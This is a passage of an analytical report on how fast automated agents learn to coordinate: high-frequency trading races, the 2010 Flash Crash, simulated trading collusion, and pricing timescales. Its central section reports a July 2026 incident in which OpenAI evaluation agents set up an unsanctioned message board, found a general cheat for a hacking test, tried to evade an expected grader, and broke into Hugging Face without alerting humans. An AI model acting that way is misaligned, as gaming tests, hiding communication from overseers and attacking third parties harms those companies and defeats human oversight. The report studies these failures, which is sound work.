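Ordinary exchange records show only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, also identified the losers by using messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their data contained 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

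Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest London-listed companies, had about one race per minute, or roughly 500 a day. The races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues attribute about 20% of all trading volume to these races.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. But market makers expect to lose some races, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.5 basis points, or £50 on a £1 million trade. About $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets.

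Racing is competition, and a firm gains nothing from it when its rivals race too. A harmful joint strategy would be something like every market maker quoting a wider gap between its buying and selling prices than its costs justify. One condition favours this, which is that six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses, so the same few programs interact all day.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

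On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, later analysed each account's E-mini trades for that day and the three days before it.

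| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level early that day, and the exchange pauses trading |
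| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities take place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it started |

The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If it kept to that target while selling 35,000 contracts, the market must have been trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, five times the average of the three previous days. Some of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another, so high volume did not necessarily mean there were plenty of buyers.

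Resales could speed up the program's selling. Suppose traders resell each of its contracts four times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Each contract the program sells then adds five to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 extra contracts in the next minute. If this continued, it would end up selling about 65% more per minute than if every contract went straight to a buyer who kept it. With eleven or more resales, its selling would keep growing even if nobody else traded.

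Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded the most while holding few contracts. They had handled about a third of the volume in the previous three days. On all four days, their combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts, and the combined holdings of the slower market makers stayed below 1,500. Together, the two groups could not have absorbed anything close to 75,000 contracts.

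High-frequency traders and slower market makers both bought at first as the price fell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price dropped further. The slower market makers held theirs until after the pause. Other traders absorbed most of the remaining imbalance. They appear to have bought futures while selling the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

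The high-frequency traders apparently did not change their strategy during the crash. On ordinary days they tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and to sell as they fell, and this relationship between their trading and prices was the same during the crash, while it changed for the slower market makers. In an early version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse.

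Analysts still disagree about the large seller's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen later documented that half of the program's sell orders were of that type.

### What a five-second pause does

The exchange automatically pauses trading when a chain of pre-set sell orders would otherwise push the E-mini outside a permitted range, which the exchange had set at six index points, or 24 ticks, in either direction. For five seconds, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

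A five-second pause is too short for most people to decide anything, but it is at least 500,000 times as long as a typical latency race. It gives programs time to post new offers and stops traders from passing contracts around. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed, while many individual shares continued to fall. This suggests the pause helped, though we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it.

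### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds recovered from a similar shock without a trading pause. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by about 0.16 percentage points and then climbed back. In a joint report the following July, staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC wrote that such a large move and reversal with no obvious cause was unprecedented in the market's recent history. The day's main economic news, on retail sales, had come out an hour before the swing. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, notes that volumes reached record highs and trading remained continuous.

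According to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*, principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and include many high-frequency traders, sharply increased their activity, first buying and then selling. Banks increased theirs less and at times withdrew their offers to sell. Both groups had already cut their exposure to volatile prices that morning, so fewer offers were available when the price move began.

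Regulators found in their report that the trading firms as a group kept supplying offers throughout the window. FIA PTG, the firms' industry group, quotes this finding and has an interest in that conclusion.

The investigators also found a lot of self-trading, in which two programs belonging to the same firm trade with each other. *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'* (Jaswal, 2015) gives the shares as 14.9% for ten-year bonds and 11.5% for the matching futures. The regulators could not determine whether this contributed to the price move. The self-trading suggests that some firms were running several programs without fully coordinating them, which makes silent coordination between rival firms that day look less likely.

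### Price spikes within a second

Much smaller events of this kind are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price changed at least ten times in the same direction within 1.5 seconds, by more than 0.8% in total.

Such a price move happens too fast for anyone to notice it and step in. Johnson and colleagues propose that it occurs when many programs with a limited range of strategies react to the same information and crowd onto the same side of the market. But their data showed prices and not traders' identities, so they could not check which programs were responsible. A single large, careless order could also produce a spike.

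Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, used data that identified high-frequency traders. During extreme moves in a single stock, these traders on average traded against the move and absorbed other people's orders. When several stocks had extreme moves at once, they took more offers from the market than they supplied. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders cause extreme moves.

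This casts doubt on the simple view that the spikes are battles between machines. It also fits the events of 2010, because a firm with a small limit on its holdings can absorb a surge of selling in one stock but reaches that limit quickly when prices fall across the market.

High-frequency trading firms use similar strategies. In *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, Boehmer, Li and Saar (2018) identified three strategies that several firms trading Canadian stocks shared. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying patterns in many series of data. Firms with the same opportunities and technology have good reasons to arrive at the same methods independently. Similar strategies can then make their programs react together, even if none of the programs has learned to cooperate.

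### Reacting is faster than learning

Programs can therefore cause harm together within seconds, without learning. The crashes and spikes above required only that several fixed rules respond to each other's effects on price and volume, not that the programs share a joint strategy.

Learning a new joint strategy is slower, because profits on individual trades are noisy and a program needs many trades to measure which behaviour earns more. Suppose a market maker is testing whether a wider gap earns it half a tick more per trade, and its profit on a single trade typically varies by five ticks either way. By a standard statistical formula, it needs about 1,600 trades at each setting to be reasonably sure. The average high-frequency account in Kirilenko and colleagues' data made about 0.4 trades per second, and at that rate the test would take a little over two hours.

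When a trading firm tests a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, it learns only what happens while rivals keep their own gaps unchanged. It will usually lose customers to them. To learn that a wider gap is profitable when every firm adopts one, it would have to accept those losses while its rivals run their own tests, and each firm's experiments would add noise to the others' results. News would also change the market during the tests. Fast computers let a program act sooner, but they do little to solve these problems.

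### Simulated traders that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs can learn to cooperate when they get enough rounds. Their main experiments use two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. Each round goes like this:

1. Both programs learn the true value of an asset that is about to expire, such as an option on its last day.
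2. Each program places an order without seeing the other's.
3. Other traders place random orders, which economists call noise.
4. A market maker sees only the total and sets the price. Some investors, who ignore news about the asset, then buy more if the price is low and less if it is high.
5. The asset pays its true value, and each program earns (value − price) × its order.

Large orders push the price towards the true value, which reduces both programs' profit on every unit. A cartel would therefore place smaller orders. As in Tran and Yu's market, two traders who both do this can each earn up to an eighth more, but either could gain for one round by placing a larger order.

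Each program's decision depends on the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, its table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries, about 14 times as many as in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. Noise also makes each result less informative, so learning is much slower. In the main setting, the programs still choose 37% of their orders at random after 20 million rounds.

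Dou and colleagues counted a pair as settled once neither strategy had changed for a million rounds. Across all their experiments, settling took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Even at one round per second during normal US trading hours, the shortest run would take over three years. In this design a round ends only when the asset pays out, so handling orders faster would not shorten the round.

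The programs earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise, but for two different reasons.

When there is little noise, the programs can collude using price triggers, because the last price shows whether both traders placed small orders. If the price moved only moderately towards the true value, both place small orders again. If it moved a lot, both place large ones, which lowers everyone's profit. In this setting, the collusion index was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

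Dou and colleagues tested for the trigger by letting the programs settle and then adding one burst of outside orders that moved the price against them. A burst equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on the next round. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively, by similar amounts, and some of the effect lasted into a second round. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price from the programs, the index fell to zero.

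With a lot of noise, the programs can't tell from prices what the other trader did, yet they still place small orders because of a learning error. Suppose a large order loses 10 when the noise goes against it and earns 30 when the noise helps, while a small order loses 5 or earns 15. The large order earns more on average, 10 compared with 5. But after a run of bad luck, its entry in the table drops below the small order's, so the program stops choosing it and never corrects the entry. A run of good luck does no lasting damage, because the program keeps choosing the large order and soon corrects the entry.

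Both programs make this mistake, and each profits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

| | Price triggers | Pruning by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | A lot of noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
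| Effect of valuing future profit less | Less collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more traders | Less collusion | Less collusion |

In both cases, other market participants are worse off. Prices reflect the asset's true value less accurately, and orders move the market more.

### Objections to the trading result

Tran and Yu's forced-deviation audit supports the second mechanism more than the first. When they made one Q-learning trader place a larger order at ordinary noise levels, its rival did not react, and the larger order raised the trader's profit by 23% of one round's competitive profit. With little noise, the rival reacted weakly, and the larger order was still profitable. However, the market Tran and Yu describe has no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues predict that triggers fail without such investors. The audit therefore does not show whether triggers work in the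 market where Dou and colleagues found them.

Restraint that comes from a learning error is easy to disrupt. A competitor that keeps testing larger orders will find them profitable. The error also disappeared when Tran and Yu's programs calculated what every possible order would have earned, not only the one they had placed. A trading firm with good records could probably make similar calculations.

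Language models have shown even less sign of forming trading cartels. Tran and Yu tested prompted models as traders, and none punished a deviation unless told to. These models earned the competitive profit or less.

A different objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that it means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues' own abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead call trading collusive when the traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's point matters legally, because collusion law focuses on communication or shared intent, but it does not affect what other investors lose.

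How much the result matters in practice depends on how firms train their programs. Dou and colleagues write that training in a live market is impractical because experiments cost money, learning is slow and real data are scarce. Hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first, which avoids the wait for billions of live rounds. But programs that different firms train separately will start trading with no experience of each other. In the pricing simulations, Q-learning programs lost most of their coordination when they were matched with programs they had not trained against.

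### Evidence from live markets

People have coordinated in real financial markets without learning algorithms. Dou and colleagues cite research going back to 1994, when Christie and Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never used certain prices for many large stocks. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, and market-making programs might learn the same kind of joint strategy.

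Dou and colleagues' evidence on programs that learn by themselves comes entirely from simulation. The studies of live trading described here address other questions. Aquilina and colleagues measured races, and Kirilenko and colleagues had four days of trades, too few to follow a strategy that develops over months. Like petrol prices, trading records don't show whether a program learned a behaviour or a programmer wrote it.

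Learning programs are already entering these markets. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or could collude without their managers' knowledge. It did not report any live trading model doing either.

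## The July 2026 incident among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 language-model agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Investigators could work out how long each stage took because the agents' messages and transcripts survive. Nobody can do this for any learning program from petrol prices or trading records.

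The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

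### Four days on the message board

| Time (UTC) | Hours since first message | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | 0 | An agent stuck on an impossible task posts a request for help |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 3 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, before 03:00 | under 4 | Agents find and confirm a general cheat, a way to work out the flag for any task |
| 9 July, about 08:30 | about 10 | A new agent arrives and soon starts coordinating the others |
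| 10 July | from 25 | Most messages concern a few large joint projects |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 35 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, 04:40 | 54 | An agent first obtains internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:00 | 65 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 have joined the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | 74 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including leading coordinators |
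| 13 July | over 97 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest; about 1,200 agents have sent over 70,000 messages and files |

The four-hour figure for the cheat comes from a short summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026).

In the first three hours, the average agent posted 22 messages, or one every eight minutes. Many agents arrived partway through, so the actual time between an agent's posts was shorter. If that time counts as one round, the group had its general cheat after roughly 30 to 60 rounds.

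The coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent gave the coordinator its notes. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

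The agents often coordinated clumsily. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. But they were quick to warn each other about failures. When one agent volunteered to run an experiment that seemed to end its own run, it took others only about ten minutes to start telling everyone not to repeat it.

New habits spread at very different speeds. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox that nobody ever used. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, and the first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that. When impersonation became a problem on 13 July, 19 agents began signing their messages within two and a half hours.

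Agents joined the attack faster than they had started using the mailboxes. After the first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within half a day. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. The total grew partly because OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July, so it does not measure how fast the idea spread.

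### Why the agents joined

Most of the agents that discussed their tasks on the board were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved through the specified flaw. If they are right, models must have passed some of those tasks by other means. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

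A cheat that worked on every task would help every stuck agent, so agents with different tasks had a reason to pool their work. They had one within four hours but were reluctant to rely on it. After reading the paper that describes the test, they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Most of their later work, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they wrongly expected.

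Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
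| Helping peers | 21 |

Helping peers comes last here, but it seems to have mattered more on the board as a whole. Agents usually shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail. One with a very large budget left hesitated before ending its run to gather information for the rest, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like several other volunteers, it believed the grader would disqualify it anyway, so it thought it had little to lose.

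Agents new to the channel could also often understand its messages at once, although these were strings of abbreviations and task names that a person would struggle to read. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model have the same advantage in matching games, though on a much smaller scale.

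Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did so.

### A joint strategy without enforcement

The agents' use of the message board fits the definition of a joint strategy. A request for help is useless unless other agents read it and reply, and the replies harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face. But coordinating on the board was much easier than running a price cartel, where each firm is tempted to undercut the others. In ExploitGym, one agent's success took nothing away from another, and sharing a discovery required little more than time. Agents pressed volunteers to keep their promises, but the board had no general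 punishment for leaving.

As far as anyone knows, the strategy also never earned the agents a reward. By 13 July they had found no general way to fool the grader they imagined, and many runs ended before the agents could submit anything. The agents kept cooperating because they hoped for a reward, whereas pricing programs in simulations settle on high prices after collecting the profits many times. The incident is therefore good evidence that language-model agents can organise a large joint effort within hours, but weak evidence about how soon rival sellers would learn to keep prices high.

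### What the agents brought with them

Agents had been leaving messages for each other before 8 July. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared software service asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes, and the notes grew into a message board. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating a security alert linked it to ExploitGym agents using such a board and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

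Tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were posting messages to each other again within a day. Wiping the memories of Cahyono's agents was enough to stop them, but erasing the old board did not stop OpenAI's agents, probably because the model's weights carried part of the habit. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when that tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

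The agents learned a good deal during the evaluation. The cheat, the division of labour and the decision to attack Hugging Face all emerged after 8 July, and an evaluation doesn't update a model's weights, so the agents must have adapted through what they read and wrote. But these agents already tended to look for each other, and agents without that training might take much longer than the hours in the timeline to coordinate, or might never start.

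The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. So its peers' example may have given it an excuse more than a new idea. Unlike Vaid's controlled experiments, the share of over 90% can't separate these effects.

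Training at OpenAI is probably not the whole explanation. Anderson cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. But Anthropic may train its models for teamwork in a similar way, so the two cases could have a common cause.

Anderson worries most that copies of one model can go wrong together. Many safety arguments are about a model that pursues a hidden goal everywhere it runs. OpenAI's agents went wrong together without needing such a goal, because the same situation pushed many copies towards the same misconduct and each could see the others doing it. The jump from 20% to over 90% in half a day fits this account. Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to drift towards more ambitious goals, but concedes that this group only pursued the modest goal of passing a test.

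### How far to trust the timeline

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were file fragments. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, so the transcripts are probably missing few of the important participants. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public details. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of May and June relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

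The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended but not when each action took place. Wijk and colleagues estimated those times from clock readings that agents happened to see. In a check against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, although estimates could be hours out where clock readings were scarce. The timing of the main steps is more certain. In OpenAI's log, the first data disclosure was on 11 July at 04:38 and the first command on Hugging Face's servers was at 16:07. These times closely match the independent account, though both accounts draw on OpenAI's records.

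The findings about the agents' motives are the weakest part of the investigation. The transcripts were too long for any team to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They found errors in its analysis and bias in favor of the agents it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They did not check the motive labels in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of the causes of its behavior.

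### How close the test was to ordinary use

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", and several of its conditions were unusual. The company had switched off safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The main model was a research prototype it never intended to release. Some agents had budgets far beyond those of its commercial products and ran for days. None was supposed to reach the open internet. Customers' agents often have internet access from the start, which removes one obstacle, but they usually run with more safeguards.

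OpenAI later measured how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. These results are preliminary, come from a company with a stake in the outcome, and don't cover the creation of message boards. One agent is also enough to start a board. If each agent became a hundred times less likely to do so, a hundred times as many agents would still start about the same number of boards.

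Other conditions in the test are common outside the laboratory: many copies of one model, a shared service they can all write to, and tasks that turn out to be impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available, although the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

Ordinary use may also differ in how soon someone notices a problem. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, more than ten days after the first message and six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI says monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been no later than about 04:40 on 10 July, when the general cheat had already existed for a day.

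## From rounds to calendar time in real deployments

No records like those of OpenAI's agents exist for agents that set prices or buy goods, so the best available way to estimate calendar time is to multiply the number of rounds in an experiment by a realistic round length.

### The conversion table

| Agent | Rounds | One a day | One an hour | One a minute | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
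| Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 2,738 years | 114 years | 1.9 years ‡ | 11.6 days ‡ |
| Actor-critic | 50,000 | 137 years | 5.7 years | 35 days ‡ | 13.9 hours ‡ |
| Language model with memory | about 20 | 20 days | 20 hours | 20 minutes † ‡ | 20 seconds † ‡ |
| Language model with a private channel | 3 | 3 days | 3 hours | 3 minutes † | 3 seconds † |

† Too fast for a reasoning model to answer. ‡ Too fast for an ordinary shop to see its profit.

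The 50,000 comes from Frick, and the 3 is the round by which Anthropic's agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. The 20, from Cahyono's pricing pilot, is the least reliable because those agents opened with high prices and may not have needed to learn anything.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a run of 1,000 rounds took about 26 hours when one of the two sellers was a reasoning language model, and about 48 hours when both were and had to answer in turn. Each decision therefore took about a minute and a half. A model that answers without reasoning first would be faster.

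Agents can get around this limit by writing a program that acts for them. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. A language model could likewise write a pricing rule once and let ordinary software apply it every second.

Waiting for profits is harder to avoid. Suppose both shops in the two-firm pricing game charge 1.925, and one wants to know whether it would earn more at 1.66. By the standard formula used earlier for the market maker, a shop that sells 100 items a day at the higher price needs about three days at each price to be reasonably sure. To be equally sure after an hour at each price, it would need to sell about 7,300 items a day, and to be equally sure after a minute at each, it would need to sell over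 400,000 a day.

The simulations behind the first two rows avoid this wait by giving the programs exact profits. A real program could learn from shorter, noisier rounds, but it would need more of them. Agents can agree on a price floor through messages alone, so the last row has no ‡.

### How often agents act and how long they last

German petrol stations show how much round length can change. They changed prices nine times a day in the data from 2016 to 2018. The Bundestag briefing *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* later put the average at 22. Since 1 April 2026, stations may legally raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports six to seven changes a day under the new rule. If each change counts as a round, 50,000 rounds would have taken about six years at 22 changes a day and would take about 21 years under the new rule.

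Slower rounds did not protect drivers from higher petrol margins. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations over a 28-day window around the change. Petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents per litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The effect was strongest at the start and then faded, whereas a learned strategy should take time to build up. A simpler explanation is that stations set high prices at noon because they can lower a price later that day but cannot raise it until the next day. The study only compares margins before and after the change, during an oil market crisis, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

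Online shops vary more. *Fashion & electronics lead global eCommerce price swings* (Salivio, 2026) describes a study in which the data company Decodo checked 12 products on each of more than 120 retailers' sites every four hours. Retail Brew's *Amazon, Walmart, and Kroger among retailers shifting prices most often* (2026) gives Decodo's totals for 2025, including 116,509 price changes at Amazon and 68,926 at Walmart. Checks four hours apart miss some changes, so the real totals are probably higher.

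Human approval can also limit how quickly rounds happen. Bichler and colleagues note that in some vendors' designs, a merchant agent prepares a price change and waits for an operator to approve it. If the operator approves changes once a day, 20 rounds take 20 days, however fast the model is.

Advertisers can get feedback faster, because a marketplace can run a new auction for its advertising slots with each search, but the sales that show whether a bid was worthwhile come later. In financial markets, the average high-frequency account in the 2010 crash data made about 0.4 trades per second. Coding agents are slower. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, teams of 80 agents on two older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) in 12 hours, or about one per agent per hour.

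Agents also change over time. Cursor could release a retrained model every five hours, while Cao and Hu put the gap between major model releases at 6 to 12 months. A firm can rewrite a prompt or clear a memory file at any time. If it replaces the model but keeps the memory file, the new model may continue the strategy recorded there.

### Four tests for a realistic risk

Judging a deployment takes more than the number of rounds to coordination and the length of each round. The four tests below and the time ranges that follow are this report's own estimates.

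**Each agent profits from the joint strategy.** In the two-firm pricing game, each firm earns 51% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. Undercutting earns 22% more than staying at the monopoly price, but only until the rival responds. In the simulated trading market, each trader earns at most an eighth more, a gain that is easier to miss in noisy results.

**Agents can see each other's actions or records.** In Keppo and colleagues' study, the overcharge fell from 22% to 7% when one of the two agents could not see its rival's prices. Prices are easy to see in many real markets. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, reports that retailers selling 99% of UK road fuel have registered with Fuel Finder, a public price service.

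**The strategy forms before partners or memory change.** If a shop clears its agent's memory every night and prices change every 15 minutes, the agent gets 96 rounds a day. This is enough for a strategy that forms in 20 rounds but not for one that takes 195.

**It does damage before someone notices and responds.** OpenAI took more than ten days to detect its agents' activity. The German government's first evaluation of the noon rule appeared about nine weeks after the rule took effect, in a market where every price is public. In nine weeks, a shop that sells 1,000 items a day at $1.80 instead of $1.47 would charge its customers about $21,000 extra.

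| Case | Estimated time until a joint strategy forms | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Retail pricing by language-model agents | 1 day to 8 months | Round length |
| Electronic trading by learning programs | 2 months to over 3 years | Noise in profits |
| Agents sharing a codebase or record | 30 minutes to 1 day | Whether the system accepts the first cheat |
| Agents buying and selling for consumers | 1 week to 3 months | How many shopping agents each seller meets |

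### Retail pricing

The short end of the range is based on 20 rounds at one per hour. The long end is based on 250 rounds at one per day, because Fish and colleagues' agents had reached high prices by about round 250. Programs that learn from scratch would need years at either pace.

Retail with two similar sellers and visible prices easily passes the first two tests. Most of the range is also shorter than the gap between major model releases. It is less clear whether anyone would notice in time, because few markets publish every price the way German petrol stations do, and a customer who sees two shops charging 1.80 doesn't know what the competitive price would be.

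The estimate applies only where both competitors use language models to set prices, which is still unusual. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as early adopters of generative AI for pricing. Other retailers use methods that don't learn by trial and error against a rival. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the fashion retailer Zalando that forecasts demand and then calculates the best price. In 23 trials across 12 markets, it earned about 6% more profit than the previous mix of manual and automated pricing.

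Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) say in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that most online sellers that automate pricing use fixed rules. Their experiment suggests that language models could raise prices through these rules without a learning period. Participants used a dashboard like those of commercial repricing tools to choose a starting price and rules for responding to a won or lost sale. Two sellers' rules then ran against each other for 50 rounds, with no changes allowed.

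Ready-made strategies, advice from a language model and warnings about price wars mostly led to higher prices. Participants chose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules, and average prices then stayed roughly level during play. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models choose the rules instead, reasoning models often picked tit-for-tat and reached much higher prices than people did. Models without reasoning more often chose to undercut, and their prices were low. If two competing shops ask a reasoning model to set up their repricing software, their prices could be high from the first day.

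Customers can also overpay while programs are still learning to compete. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, pairs of programs reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds when both calculated what every price would have earned. At 15 minutes per round, that is up to 104 days. When only one program did this, pairs took a median of 50,000 rounds, or 17 months.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, collected results for 2,382 Amazon search terms every three hours for a year. Here, by contrast, prices were lower where algorithmic pricing was common and shoppers compared few products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Advertising is a cost to sellers, so those whose programs learn to bid less for it can charge less. The marketplace then loses advertising income, and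 customers gain. Zhao and Berman caution that their evidence is a correlation, but it shows that coordination between sellers need not raise prices.

### Electronic trading

To test a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, the market maker needs a little over an hour at each setting. If a capable agent needed 250 such rounds, they would take about 43 trading days, or two months. The longest estimate comes from Dou and colleagues' simulations, whose fastest run would take over three years at one round per second.

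The long end of the range is more likely. Tran and Yu's language models did not form trading cartels, and the two-month figure assumes 250 rounds, a number taken from a pricing game with much clearer feedback. The possible gain is also small, and traders can see market prices and volumes more easily than who placed which order. A firm is unlikely to leave a trading program unchanged for three years, so programs that learn slowly would fail the test on replacement.

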